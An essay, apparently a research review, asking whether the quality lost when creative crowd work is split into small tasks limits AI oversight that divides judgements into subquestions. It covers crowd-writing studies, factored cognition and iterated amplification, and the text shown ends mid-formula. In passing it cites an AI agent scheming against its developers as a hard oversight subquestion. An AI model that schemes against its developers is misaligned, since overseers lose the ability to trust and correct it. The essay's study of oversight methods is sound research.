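# Does the loss of quality in divided creative crowd work limit the oversight of AI by subquestions?

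## The crowdsourcing claim and the oversight proposals it is set against

Crowdsourcing means giving work to a large, loosely organised group of people, usually over the internet and usually for small payments. It became common after 2005, when Amazon launched Mechanical Turk, a website where "requesters" post tasks and registered workers choose which to do. Some crowdsourcing researchers hold that certain kinds of work get worse when split into small jobs for separate people, and that some work cannot be done this way at all. AI safety researchers have proposed splitting a different kind of work, judging an AI system's output, by turning one hard question about the output into many easier ones. If the crowdsourcing researchers are right, these proposals may face the same problem, depending on the basis for the crowdsourcing claim and on exactly what the overseers want to divide.

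### Microtasks

Most jobs on Mechanical Turk are microtasks, small jobs that a worker can do in a few minutes without knowing the larger project. Suppose a museum wants to know which of its ten thousand photographs show a bridge. The requester writes one set of instructions, and a program shows each photograph to, say, three workers, who never meet. The program then combines their answers, taking the majority where they disagree. *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization* (2016) describes an ideal microtask as one that takes a few minutes, includes all the information the worker needs, can be done independently of other workers' tasks, and produces a piece that fits with the others into a larger result.

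Crowds have also proofread documents and captioned live speech this way. Splitting work into smaller tasks often improves the results. The survey *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) reports that simplifying a complex task makes the work take longer but raises its quality. *Break It Down*, by Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, found the same pattern in arithmetic, sorting and transcription.

### Where the claim comes from

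In the preface to *Macrotask Crowdsourcing*, a research collection they edited, Khan, Papangelis and colleagues (2019) make a strong form of the claim that some work cannot be divided this way. They write that complex tasks "would yield meaningless results if decomposed", because the areas of knowledge involved depend on one another and the worker has to keep the whole in view. Their examples of these tasks, which they call macrotasks, are writing a story, writing a news article and defining a research methodology.

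The same four people use "macrotask" differently in the book's first chapter, where it means a larger job that needs time, skill or knowledge of the whole. They sort macrotasks by how well they divide and how well people understand their structure, and two of the four resulting types divide well. Editing a document and planning an itinerary are both macrotasks, for example, yet an expert can design a workflow that breaks either one up. The chapter uses "non-decomposable tasks" for the narrower class of jobs that lose their value when divided. These jobs are hard to divide because a change in one part can force changes in others. The chapter's definition of this class is also milder than the preface. It covers problems that are "impractical or even impossible" to subdivide, which includes some that could be divided, though not practically.

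The preface cites two sources as evidence. The one on stories describes Mechanical Novel, a system by Kim and colleagues in which crowd workers do write fiction through small tasks, with rounds of shared goal-setting in between. The other is by Schmitz and Lykourentzou (2018), the second of whom is also one of the book's editors. *Online sequencing of non-decomposable macrotasks in expert crowdsourcing* studies how to schedule such tasks and doesn't demonstrate that they can't be decomposed.

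*It's about time*, a preprint by Schmitz and Lykourentzou (2018), proposes an algorithm that assigns expert workers to jobs day by day. The workers are available on different days, charge different wages and know different subjects. Jobs arrive without warning, each with a budget and a minimum quality. Only one worker at a time may work on a job, and each improves what the last one left. The preprint gives three reasons for this rule. The first is that such jobs often do not decompose easily, and the support for this is a remark in brackets that nobody can write a document by splitting it into sentences. The other two reasons are practical. Getting several experts online at once is hard, and it is easier to see what each worker added if they take turns.

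The preprint's experiments compare schedules. In a simulation with 1,000 workers and 600 jobs over 30 days, the algorithm completed 355 jobs, while the best rival that also worked without knowledge of the future completed 114. The authors then recruited 60 people on a real platform to write news articles about a football corruption scandal and about self-driving cars. Their algorithm brought five of six articles up to the required quality within eight days, and a rival schedule managed three of six. Every worker received the whole document under both schedules, so the result doesn't show whether giving workers fragments would have done any harm.

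The mathematics has no room for interdependence either. The quality of a job in the model is the sum of the expertise of the people who worked on it:

q<sub>j</sub> = Σ e<sub>ik</sub>, summed over the workers i assigned to job j in subject k.

Under the formula, a worker worth 2 and a worker worth 3 make a job worth 5, in either order. To capture a story or a research plan, where one person's contribution can spoil or rescue another's, the formula would need a term for how contributions affect each other. The authors note that they could extend the model to let several people work at once. None of this is a fault in a scheduling paper, but it means that non-decomposability is an assumption of the work, and the preface cites it as if it were a finding.

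Elsewhere in the book, *Crowdsourcing Coordination* (Kim and Robert, 2019) cites the same work by Schmitz and Lykourentzou for a weaker statement, that macrotasks are "sometimes but not always" decomposable, which hardly anyone would dispute. Some versions of the claim also cover conversation, but none of these authors lists it. Their examples are documents, plans and designs. A conversation may well resist division for similar reasons, since each reply depends on what came before, but that is an argument by analogy and needs its own evidence.

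Khan and colleagues acknowledge that, as of 2019, they knew of only one empirical study devoted to the trade-offs of breaking macrotasks into microtasks. In that study, by Cheng and colleagues, the divided work came out better. Khan and colleagues reasonably reply that its "macrotasks" were tiny (adding ten numbers, for instance), so the results reveal little about work that calls for creativity or leadership. Their claim about stories and research plans is plausible, especially to people who have written something by committee, but the one study they knew of did not test it.

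### Why overseers want to divide judgements

An oversight judgement is a verdict on whether an AI's output or conduct is correct, honest or safe. An assessor is a person or AI system that answers a question to help reach such a verdict. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write that the basic difficulty is that people must evaluate longer and more complex outputs with every new generation of models. A reviewer cannot properly read a hundred-page engineering design in an hour, and even with a month may not know enough hydrology or law to find what is wrong with it.

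Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, call decomposition, or dividing a judgement into subtasks, a core strategy for overseeing systems more capable than their overseers, though they add that not all tasks decompose naturally and that subtasks can lose context. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that existing proposals also assume a single human can give a clear and correct answer to each subquestion. One subquestion could well be how relevant a given experiment is to whether a new AI agent is scheming against its developers, and experts may disagree about that as much as they disagree about the whole question. Dividing a question still helps if the pieces are easier to judge than the original, but not if the hard part simply moves into one of them.

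### Factored cognition and iterated amplification

The most ambitious version of the idea comes from Ought, a nonprofit that spent several years on it. Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines the term in its title as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning tasks into many small and mostly independent ones. In a 2018 talk, Ought explained how this would work. Each question gets a "workspace", where one person spends perhaps fifteen minutes and can answer the question or pose subquestions. Each subquestion opens a new workspace for somebody else, who sees the subquestion and anything attached to it but not the rest of the tree of questions. Answers are passed back up the tree until the person at the top can answer the original question.

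The isolation is deliberate. If no one carries knowledge in their head from one workspace to the next, every step of the reasoning is recorded, so others can inspect it and a machine can learn to imitate it.

Iterated amplification uses the same kind of division to train an AI system. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, illustrate it with a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. The long-term results of either design would take a decade to come in, and a snap human judgement may be poor. So a person, H, works with copies of a model, X:

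1. H receives the question Q, "Which design is better?", and asks a first subquestion, such as which one costs less. A copy of X answers it.
2. H asks further subquestions, about how useful each design would be and what might go wrong with it, and copies of X answer those too.
3. H weighs the subanswers and gives a final answer, A. This is recomposition, the combining of answers to subquestions into one, and here it takes a value judgement, because somebody has to decide how much risk is worth how much money.
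4. X trains on the pair (Q, A), learning to give the combined answer directly.
5. The cycle starts again with the improved X.

The authors write Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X) for the person (H) and the copies of X working together. At first X answers at random and H does all the real work. X learns to answer the questions H can answer alone, so H can then use its help with slightly harder ones, and so on. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines answers, and this imitator produces most of the training data. The finished X does not have to divide questions and may learn to treat the transit question as a whole. The authors count this as an advantage because they accept that solving an interesting problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than considering it all together.

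Amplification differs from microtask work such as labelling photographs in two ways. First, H can wait for one answer before choosing the next question, so the pieces need not be independent of each other as parallel microtasks are. Second, amplification has to meet a lower standard. Critics of microtask work compare a story made in pieces with one that a competent person writes whole, whereas amplification only has to make H and several copies of X do better than one copy of X alone. An improvement of ten per cent from ten copies would still give X something to learn from. A division of the work can therefore waste effort and still meet this standard, but not if it produces meaningless answers.

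The 2018 experiments did not test whether people can find such divisions. Christiano and colleagues used five toy problems and replaced H with a hand-written program. In one problem, the model had to say where an element ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle. The program asked where the element goes after half as many repetitions, then asked the same question again from there, with one extra step if the number was odd. With divisions like these, X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. The program supplied only 6,000 to 24,000 responses per task, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. This is good evidence that the training loop is stable when the divisions are sound. But a shuffle divides perfectly, by a rule that anyone can write down, and Christiano and colleagues say that the results "don't shed any light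 on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". Their case for real tasks rests on an analogy with human organisations, which often outperform individuals.

Ought studied that gap. *solving math problems by relay* reports an experiment in which programmers worked in ten-minute turns. It refers to the Factored Cognition Hypothesis and describes the research as exploring whether complex cognitive tasks can be solved by repeatedly dividing them into self-contained subtasks. "Self-contained" is a strict condition. A person should be able to do one subtask of a hard physics problem without having seen the problem or even knowing that it is about physics, which is never how ordinary teams work.

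In the 2018 talk, Ought left open how far the hypothesis holds and gave an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook as a case that looked especially hard. A student who gets that far has built up concepts over weeks, and nobody can hand those over in a fifteen-minute slot. The knowledge would have to go into explicit notes and questions instead, and the speaker was not sure how. Such knowledge is quite close to what the crowdsourcing researchers mean by global context, and the two groups disagree about whether enough explicit structure can replace it.

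### Three ways to divide a judgement

A judgement can be divided in several ways, and the way it is divided affects which knowledge the assessor loses. Suppose an AI has written a long plan for the transit system and the overseers want to know whether to trust the plan.

They could divide by part, giving each assessor one chapter. This is the natural choice when the plan is too long for any one person to read, and it is the closest to microtask work. Interdependence should also cause the most problems here. If the timetable in chapter three needs more trains than the budget in chapter nine pays for, each chapter can still look fine to its assessor.

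Division by criterion keeps the plan whole, with one assessor judging its overall cost and another its overall safety. *When Should Humans Step In* (2026) does this for scientific peer review, splitting a reviewer's task into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the rigour of the evidence, so that human attention can go to the aspects where an AI reviewer is least certain. Everyone keeps the whole paper in view but still has to read it, so this does little for an output that is simply too long.

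The overseers could also divide the checking by inference step. For example, if a plan relies on the claims that faster trains will draw commuters out of their cars and that this will cut traffic enough to close a road, one assessor checks only whether the second claim follows from the first. Ought tried a version of this, called factored evaluation, on arguments about film reviews. An assessor doesn't need to read everything or know every subject. But assessors may miss what the argument leaves out, because they check only the steps it includes.

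The evidence is mixed even for simple labelling. *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025) reports an experiment in which 555 crowd workers sorted 1,000 app store reviews by the aspect of software quality they mentioned. Workers seemed to do better when the researchers split the choice into two consecutive tasks with fewer categories each, which is roughly a division by criterion. But app store reviews are short, and each worker could read the whole review. Khan and colleagues describe an older video study by Vondrick and colleagues in which, by contrast, workers who marked every object in a segment took longer but produced better labels than workers who followed one object each. A worker who has made sense of a busy scene can use that understanding for every object in it, but when the objects are divided among workers, each worker has to make sense of the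 scene again.

These are at least cases of judging, whereas the stories, articles and research plans in the crowdsourcing claim all have to be made. A writer who changes the ending may have to go back and change the beginning, a difficulty that someone judging a finished text doesn't have. Software offers a hint that this difference matters. According to *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization*, a requester can list all the microtasks for testing and verification in advance, but in coding each finished piece can create new ones. Still, judging can also depend on how the parts fit together. An assessor who sees only one part can't check whether a plot holds together, or whether an AI's account of its work matches what it did forty pages earlier. The question here is only whether evidence about making things in pieces tells us anything about judging them in pieces.

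## Short stories written by a crowd

*Mechanical Novel* (Kim, Sterman and colleagues, 2017), which Khan and colleagues cited for their claim about stories, does divide the writing. Strangers on Mechanical Turk wrote short fiction through tasks of two to eight minutes each. Kim and colleagues accept that stories are hard to divide, so they kept the tasks small but had the workers first agree on what the whole story needed.

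### Drafting, criticising and revising

The system starts from a short prompt, such as one about a boy named Malcolm who drifts in a runaway hot air balloon to a city in the sky. Five workers each write their own version of the first scene, and other workers vote for the best one. The system repeats this for each scene until the first draft has six. Writing the scenes in order lets later workers use the names and mood from earlier ones, but nobody has planned the story, and some drafts change direction partway through.

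Then a new group reads the whole draft and writes five critiques. Each critique names something the worker liked, something they wish were different, and a "what if", which is a concrete change that might improve the story. Other workers vote, and the winning "what if" becomes the goal for that round. In Malcolm's story, the goal might be for him to learn how important family is.

Ten workers next choose the scenes that must change to meet the goal, and write a sentence on how each should change. The system unlocks scenes with at least four votes for editing. Workers vote on the best suggestion for each unlocked scene, then several write new versions of the scene and others pick the winner. The system then returns to the critiques for another round.

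The system deals with interdependence through the unlocking vote. If Malcolm is to apologise to his grandfather at the end, an earlier scene may need a quarrel, and voters can unlock both scenes. But this only works if they notice the connection.

Kim and colleagues had tried other ways to give the crowd a direction. When workers voted on an outline first, later workers followed it so closely that the story barely developed, perhaps because they feared losing their pay if they wrote anything unexpected. Workers could agree on a theme or a moral, but they had trouble turning it into edits. A critique of an existing draft was specific enough for the next worker to act on.

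### What readers preferred

For the main study, the crowd wrote first drafts from five prompts, including the one about Malcolm and one about a girl who loses a toy elephant. One copy of each draft went through five rounds of Mechanical Novel, and the other went through five rounds of a control workflow, in which workers voted on which scenes to edit and then edited them without a shared goal. Each story took an average of about eleven days and 225 different workers.

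Afterwards 215 new workers each compared the two versions of one story side by side. They preferred the Mechanical Novel version by 133 votes to 82, and also answered more specific questions:

| Which story... | Mechanical Novel | Control |
|---|---|---|
| did you like better overall? | 133 | 82 |
| has a more complete plot? | 145 | 67 |
| has better imagery and description? | 162 | 52 |
| is more original? | 136 | 75 |
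| makes better use of style? | 143 | 72 |
| is more coherent? | 115 | 98 |
| has fewer grammar and spelling mistakes? | 82 | 130 |

Every difference except the one for coherence is statistically significant. The shared goal seems to have led workers to focus on the story rather than on proofreading. The researchers classified 37% of the edits in Mechanical Novel as developing a character, against 6% in the control. The control workers more often corrected errors or rewrote a scene from scratch.

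The size of the preference calls for caution because the 215 people voted on only five pairs of stories, about 43 people to a pair. One or two stories that happened to turn out well could account for much of the margin, and the significance test doesn't allow for this because it counts each vote as independent evidence.

The Mechanical Novel stories were also much longer, averaging 1,011 words against 624. Readers may have been rewarding length, since a longer story has more room for description and a proper ending. *Agents' Room* (2024), a study of stories that several AI agents write together, gives some reason to doubt this. Its human raters preferred the longer of two stories in about 51% of comparisons, excluding ties. However, the systems with the longest stories were also the most repetitive, which could have offset a preference for length. And if the extra words in Mechanical Novel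 went into developing the characters, they are partly what the method was meant to produce.

The larger limitation is that the study doesn't measure how much quality is lost by dividing the work, because both workflows split each story into small tasks for many people. The vote of 133 to 82 shows that readers preferred stories divided with a shared goal to stories divided without one. To measure the loss from dividing, the researchers would have needed a third set of stories, each by one worker who started from the same prompt and revised for a comparable time. Such a worker might have written much better stories than both crowds, or might have lost interest by the third round. The study does count against the strongest version of the claim, that dividing creative work gives "meaningless results", since readers could compare the stories for plot and style, and 82 of the 215 votes went to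 the version written without a shared goal.

Kim and colleagues interpret the coherence result to mean that readers found all the stories inconsistent. The vote can't show this, because readers chose between two versions, and two coherent stories could also have split them 115 to 98. The stories themselves and the workers' comments are better evidence. One worker on the balloon story complained that the author of the previous paragraph "didn't seem to know much about hot air balloons".

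Two other studies have an undivided baseline. In *Exploring Improvisational Approaches to Social Knowledge Acquisition*, Feng, Carstensdottir and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers to write short scenes between two characters. Some wrote both characters, while others worked in pairs and took turns, each writing one character's actions. The study collected 363 stories from 175 people. Other workers then rated how well each story made sense and held together, and their ratings did not differ significantly between stories by one author and stories by two. The pairs scored better on automatic measures, such as how similar neighbouring sentences were.

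This is limited evidence that two people can write a short scene together without making it incoherent. Finding no difference doesn't show that there is none. Feng and colleagues also gave the single-author task to anyone who had waited more than five minutes for a partner, so people were not assigned to the two groups purely at random. And taking turns is a mild form of division, because each writer responds to what the other has just written.

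*Agents' Room* compares a single AI model that writes a story from start to finish with a system that has separate planning and writing agents. An AI evaluator preferred the system's stories, which were about twice as long. The planning agents left their ideas in a scratchpad for the writing agents to use, so here too the divided work included a way to pass on the plan.

### Finding what is wrong with a story

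Before the writing study, Kim and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that is more relevant to oversight, because part of it measures judging. A fiction writer with over ten years' experience wrote a short story and made six versions of it, each with one deliberate fault. One version ended by suddenly announcing that everything had been a dream. In another, the main character, a child, talked like an adult. Workers ran each workflow three times on each version, with one round of revision per run.

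The researchers counted how often workers voted to change a part of the story that really contained the fault:

| Fault | Mechanical Novel | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt ending | 19 of 31 (61%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Unnecessary extra characters | 21 of 30 (70%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| Child who talks like an adult | 20 of 30 (67%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |
| Switch from third to first person | 17 of 30 (57%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
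| Flat description in place of action | 7 of 30 (23%) | 7 of 31 (23%) |
| Typos | 3 of 32 (9%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

A goal helped workers find the abrupt ending, a fault in the plot, but made them much worse at finding typos. Only these two differences are statistically significant.

The goal came from other workers, who had read the story and written critiques. When the winning critique was that the ending was a letdown, the next group needed little literary judgement to vote for the last scene. So the 61% reflects the work of two groups, one that identified the problem and one that located it. It also rests on fewer independent cases than the 31 votes suggest. About ten workers voted in each of the three rounds, so the votes depended on about three goals, and one lucky critique could have moved a third of the votes.

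The two groups may also have seen different amounts of the story. The Mechanical Novel voters could look through all of it, and needed to in order to decide which parts a goal affected. The description of the control workflow doesn't specify how much its voters read. If they also had the whole story, the goal explains the difference, but if they had less, their narrower view may explain part of it. Either way, the group that did better on plot was not judging isolated scenes. It had one question to answer about the whole story, which is close to division by criterion.

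The experiment is fairly encouraging for overseers who ask specific questions, but it suggests a risk in asking only one. A crowd that checks an AI's research report and agrees that the conclusion looks too strong may examine the conclusion carefully and miss a wrong number in the methods. A separate task could ask about the numbers. In Mechanical Novel, each round pursued only one goal, and the crowd tended to vote against the less exciting ones. In the writing study, workers suggested fixing technical problems 18 times, and the crowd chose such a goal once.

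Finding a fault was also easier than repairing it. Mechanical Novel workers located the extra characters 70% of the time, but none of their four edits to that story removed the problem. There were too few edits for firm comparisons, but an assessor would only need to point to the right scene, not fix it.

### The mother in *The Blue Elephant*

Kim and colleagues print one complete story from Mechanical Novel, *The Blue Elephant*. Kaley is five when her grandmother gives her a stuffed elephant that once belonged to her mother, who died when Kaley was a baby. On Kaley's sixth birthday the elephant disappears. She searches her room all day and starts to cry. Her mother then gives her peanuts to lure it back, even though she died years earlier.

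Each scene makes sense alone. In one, a girl treasures a keepsake from her dead mother, and in the other, a mother comforts her daughter. An assessor who received only the second scene and the question "Does this make sense?" would be right to say yes. The scenes contradict each other only when combined, so someone needs information from both to find the fault.

The story has more problems of this kind. The peanuts work, and Kaley wakes to find the elephant in her bed, but in the next paragraph she is on the road calling for it. Early on, the grandmother is alive and part of the mother lives on in the elephant. At the end, the elephant carries the grandmother's spirit, Kaley mourns her grandmother as "gone too soon", and the elephant asks Kaley to pass on a message to her mother.

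Kim and colleagues also use this story to show what their method does well. Workers rewrote the beginning to explain where the elephant came from, and the ending returns to that history, giving the story a theme that the control version lacks. The new beginning included the dead mother. If the peanuts scene was already there, the revision that improved the story also created its worst contradiction. The unlocking vote should have opened the peanuts scene too, but too few voters, if any, saw the connection.

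The people who wrote critiques had read the whole story, and presumably so had the people who chose the scenes to unlock, so it would be wrong to blame the contradiction on workers who saw only fragments. Unless the last revision introduced it, it survived at least one round in which readers of the whole story could have objected. They may have missed it or cared more about something else.

### Counting the checks

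If overseers want to check a six-scene story by subquestions and also catch contradictions between scenes, they need six questions to cover the scenes one at a time and 15 more to compare every pair, since n scenes have n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Some contradictions appear only when three scenes are compared together, and there are 20 groups of three. For example, a story could have one scene in which the elephant can only be in the house or the garden, another in which it isn't in the house, and a third in which it isn't in the garden. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three.

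The quality of the story, Q, can be written as a sum to show where these checks come in:

Q = Σ a<sub>i</sub> + Σ b<sub>ij</sub> + Σ c<sub>ijk</sub> + …

Here a<sub>i</sub> is how good scene i is by itself, b<sub>ij</sub> is how much the fit between scenes i and j adds or takes away, and c<sub>ijk</sub> is the same for three scenes. The sum can continue up to a term for all six scenes, which would capture a theme that runs through the whole story. In *The Blue Elephant*, the opening and the peanuts scene have fine a terms but a very negative b term. Schmitz and Lykourentzou's scheduling model has no b or c terms.

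The formula can fit any score for six scenes if it includes terms of high enough order, so a fit is not evidence that the judgement divides well. That depends on how many of the terms beyond the first sum matter, and on whether anyone can tell in advance which ones do. A list of unrelated product reviews has almost no terms that matter beyond the first sum, while a detective story may have dozens.

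It also quantifies the difference between writing and judging. A writer who changes the first scene changes one a term, five b terms and ten c terms, and repairing the resulting damage in another scene changes that scene's terms too. Judging doesn't change the terms, so separate assessors can check them in any order or all at once. But someone still has to check the pairs, which the assessors can't do if each sees only one scene.

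Checking all fifteen pairs of scenes separately takes 30 scene readings, while one person can read the six scenes once and compare any pair. Dividing the check this way makes little sense for a story of a thousand words. A document of a hundred pages has 4,950 pairs of pages and 161,700 groups of three, and no overseer would have them all checked.

A well-chosen question can avoid most of this work. Six assessors could each read one scene and answer "Is Kaley's mother alive in this scene?" Most would reply that they can't tell, but one would answer no and another yes, and whoever combined the answers would see the conflict. The assessors' isolation does no harm here, because their answers supply the one fact that has to be compared across scenes. But somebody has to think of asking about the mother. The assessors could instead list every fact in their scene, but a worker who has only the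 peanuts scene has no particular reason to note that the mother is alive.

### Keeping the whole story in view

An earlier system made one person responsible for holding the story together. *Ensemble* (Kim, Cheng and Bernstein, 2014) describes a website on which a lead author divides a story into scenes and posts a request for each, such as to show how two characters meet. Contributors write alternative drafts, comment and vote, but the leader decides what goes in. The design was a response to the failures of *A Million Penguins*, a novel that anyone could edit, which was vandalized and had no clear direction, and of a site where each person added one sentence, which produced stories that didn't hold together.

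The researchers tested Ensemble with a month-long contest for stories of up to 1,000 words about what happens to stolen bicycles. People started 55 stories and submitted 20. The crowd supplied ideas and criticism, but most of the text still went through the lead author. Half of lead authors' activity on the site was revising their own drafts, and they often took an idea from a contribution and wrote it in their own words. One contributor wrote a draft in which the bicycles could talk. The lead author had never considered this idea and made it central to the story.

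The contest doesn't show whether this makes better stories, and Kim and colleagues left that question for later work. They rated the 20 entries themselves and found no relationship between a story's quality and the number of people who worked on it. But the typical team had two members and only two entries had a single author, so there was little to compare.

Ensemble's leader resembles the person in iterated amplification who chooses the subquestions and combines the answers. But the leader has read the whole story, while the person in amplification may have only the answers. The leader's understanding of the story is also hard to convey in instructions. Feldman and McInnis (2020), in *How We Write with Crowds*, reviewed 24 systems for writing with crowds and interviewed their designers. One designer wrote a sentence against drilling for oil in Alaska and asked workers to expand it, and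 they returned text strongly in favour of drilling.

Feldman and McInnis found that workers in these systems often see very little of the growing text, sometimes only what they have written themselves. Mechanical Novel shows workers more, but everyone who writes a critique or chooses which scenes to unlock has to read the whole story. Kim and colleagues kept the stories short for this reason. They add that the method depends on what non-experts can evaluate. They suggest that a crowd could probably set sensible goals for the structure of a research paper, but would be less able to say how the paper compares with earlier work.

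Both limits affect long or specialised outputs, where overseers most want help. For longer works, Kim and colleagues propose applying the method in layers, with the crowd first agreeing on the overall structure and then expanding the chapters. They did not test this, and everyone could miss a contradiction between two chapters if it did not appear in the outline.

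## Articles, conversations and other work split among workers

*Mechanical Novel* compared two kinds of divided work but did not test what one writer would have done with the same prompt. Several other experiments compare divided with undivided work, on tasks from adding up a receipt to writing computer code. The older experiments used workers on crowdsourcing sites, who may do badly because they are hurried and poorly paid. More recent ones use language models, which are not affected by boredom or pay, so any loss of quality is easier to trace to the division of the work.

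### Small tasks done by one person

Cheng and colleagues recruited 110 people online and gave each of them one type of task. Everyone did the task both whole and in pieces, with and without interruptions.

- **Arithmetic (42 people):** add up ten prices on a receipt, or see one price at a time and add it to a running total.
- **Sorting (28 people):** put seven lists of numbers in order of how many odd numbers each contains, or compare two lists at a time while a program works out the order.
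- **Transcription (40 people):** type out 30 seconds of an audiobook, or do the same in five short clips.

People made fewer mistakes in all three tasks when the work was split into pieces. In the paper's statistical model, the chance of a wrong receipt total falls from about 10% to 5%. This is a rough estimate, since the extra time for arithmetic is 19 seconds in the same model but 42 in the paper's text. Sorting also took longer in pieces. Transcription did not take significantly longer, perhaps because people who had the whole clip already paused it about five times. On average, 77% of participants said the pieces were easier.

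Cheng and colleagues suggest that the pieces helped because they moved some mental work onto the screen. Someone who types in a running total no longer has to remember it. The same person did every piece, so nothing could get lost between workers, and the pieces combined by an exact rule. The experiment is good evidence for working in small steps, but it doesn't test dividing them among different people.

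### Articles written by strangers

CrowdForge, a system that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built in 2011, gave the steps of a task to different people. To produce an encyclopedia article, one worker wrote an outline of section headings. For each heading, several others each submitted one fact and its source. Another worker turned those facts into a paragraph, and the software joined the paragraphs.

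The researchers produced five articles about New York City this way. Each took about 36 small tasks and cost $3.26 on average. They paid eight other workers $3.05 each to write a whole article alone. Fifteen new workers then rated each article on its facts, spelling, structure and general appeal. The crowd's articles averaged 4.01 out of 5, compared with 3.75 for the individuals' articles and 3.95 for an article on the city from the Simple English Wikipedia. The crowd's articles also varied less in quality, although one started from a bad outline that spoiled the later steps.

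This is the opposite of what the crowdsourcing claim predicts, but there were only thirteen articles and the difference was borderline significant (p = .05). The crowd's articles were also longer, at 658 words against 393. A person paid three dollars for an entire article has good reason to stop early, while 36 people can each contribute a few minutes. An interested writer with a whole afternoon might have beaten both groups. The subject was also easy to divide, because a section on New York's history depends very little on the section about its subway.

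In another task, workers filled in a table comparing family cars on points such as safety and reliability. The crowd finished it in 54 small tasks for $3.70. The researchers couldn't get anyone to make a similar table alone, even when they offered more than the whole group had earned, so dividing the work was the only realistic way to get this table made in that market.

CrowdForge worked less well on a scientific paper. The researchers wanted a news story about a study of how social influence makes songs popular. Workers who received the whole paper struggled to identify its most important points, so the researchers gave them the abstract instead. Four raters, including a journalist and the study's first author, scored the opening paragraphs from 1.25 to 6.25 out of 7. None of the openings or the crowd's descriptions of the research mentioned an important finding, that it was very hard to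 predict which songs would succeed. The study's author remarked that many professional reporters had missed it too, so dividing the work may not have caused the omission. But anyone who read only the crowd's text would have had no reason to ask about that finding.

Recomposition sometimes improved on individual work. Twenty workers each wrote an outline for an article on an oil spill, and twenty others each merged three of these outlines without adding anything new. Raters chose the merged outline in 61% of comparisons. The workers who did the merging had each seen three complete outlines, which is more than most crowd workers see.

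### Colleagues who knew the subject

Strangers on Mechanical Turk lack context and much reason to care. In *Supporting Collaborative Writing with Microtasks*, Teevan, Iqbal and von Veh (2016) tried small tasks with people who had both. They asked 19 Microsoft employees, in six groups, to write reports about their own projects with a tool called MicroWriter. Group members typed in short ideas, labeled each one, and agreed on a common set of labels. Each person then wrote paragraphs from a few related ideas without having to consider the rest of the report.

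Teevan and colleagues had no baseline of undivided work, because they thought the groups and their topics were too different for a numerical comparison with ordinary writing tools. Of the 14 people who answered a survey, seven agreed that the report was a useful starting point and none disagreed. Twelve enjoyed coming up with ideas, but ten disliked merging the labels, the step where the group had to settle how everyone's ideas fitted together.

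The groups talked more than the design required. People had to ask colleagues what an idea meant before they could label it. Some couldn't work out what their own labels had meant once the software showed the labels without the ideas. Not seeing the big picture was sometimes stressful. The participants knew the project and wanted a good report, so low pay and indifference can't explain their trouble with missing context.

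Teevan and colleagues also used MicroWriter to write the discussion section of their own paper. Small tasks turned 61 ideas into a draft of 20 paragraphs. Then they merged related paragraphs and edited the text by hand, when they could read the whole draft.

### A conversation partner made of many people

Crowd workers can also share a conversation. In 2013 Lasecki, Wesley and colleagues, in *Chorus*, presented a chat assistant that seems to its users to be one person and is really a changing group of crowd workers. It works like this:

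1. A user sends a message, such as a request for things to do in Houston that aren't too touristy.
2. Several workers read it along with the conversation so far. Any of them can search the web and propose a reply.
3. The workers vote on one another's proposals, and the user receives a reply once a majority of the connected workers support it.
4. A second group of workers picks out facts that may matter later, such as the user's budget, and puts them in a shared "working memory" for workers who join partway through.

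Workers earned three cents for each proposal the crowd accepted and one cent for voting for an accepted one. In an early version, the same workers handled both the chat and the memory, but this was too much work.

Voting removed many of the mistakes. In the Houston conversation, a confused worker kept recommending places in Boston, and none of those messages reached the user. Across 960 messages in the main study, 88.3% of proposals were on topic, compared with 95.6% of the messages that users saw. The crowd fully answered about 93% of users' questions.

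Lasecki and colleagues compared Chorus, which uses a group of workers, with a single worker. Twelve people followed scripts about travel, dogs, dates and lasagna, talking sometimes to a group and sometimes to one worker. Users got the information they wanted in all 24 sessions with a group. A third of the sessions with one worker failed because the worker never responded or hadn't finished within half an hour. Single workers also took 103 seconds on average to reply, twice as long as the voting group.

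This is a fair test of which service to buy, but it gives little evidence about whether a conversation stays coherent when it is divided among workers. The single workers failed because they were slow or absent, and the paper has no separate score for how coherent their conversations were. Chorus also divides the work less than it seems to, because every worker could see the current conversation and answer the whole message. Step 2 is therefore closer to asking several people the same question and keeping the best answer. The conversation is instead divided over time, as workers leave and others replace them, and the working memory is meant to help new workers pick up what they missed. When Lasecki and colleagues gave new workers notes from an invented earlier chat, the workers used facts from the notes unprompted in eight of ten conversations.

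Chorus opened to the public in 2016. *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (Huang, Lasecki and colleagues, 2017) describes its first month, when 59 people held 320 conversations of about 11 minutes each. Some went very well, including a long exchange about what luggage a user could take on a flight. But Chorus told one user that it was in the United Kingdom and another that it was in Florida. When asked who should be the Democratic candidate for president, it answered Bernie Sanders twice and then Hillary Clinton. Workers couldn't agree on when a conversation was over, so they kept asking if there was anything else, until one user asked why. One worker posted the letter "a" fifty times on the board of shared facts, where posts didn't need a vote.

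The workers' answers about where Chorus is may each have been true of the worker who typed them. A vote can select a sensible reply, but it can't determine where Chorus is, because there is no fact for the workers to find. Huang and colleagues list questions about the assistant's identity and questions of opinion among those the crowd had trouble agreeing on. Workers can agree more easily on a luggage allowance because anyone can look it up. Overseers of AI may likewise find it easier to agree on subquestions about facts than on subquestions about how much risk is acceptable.

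### Language models in place of the crowd

A language model can do a whole task, and copies of the same model can do the parts. The copies, or agents, have the same ability and differ only in their instructions and in what they can see. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, used this to measure the cost of division quite directly. They wrote 32 kinds of puzzle that one model can usually solve with all the information, such as finding the shortest path across a map. They then gave two copies of the model half the information each and let them exchange messages up to 50 times. The loss is

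tax = s<sub>solo</sub> − s<sub>pair</sub>,

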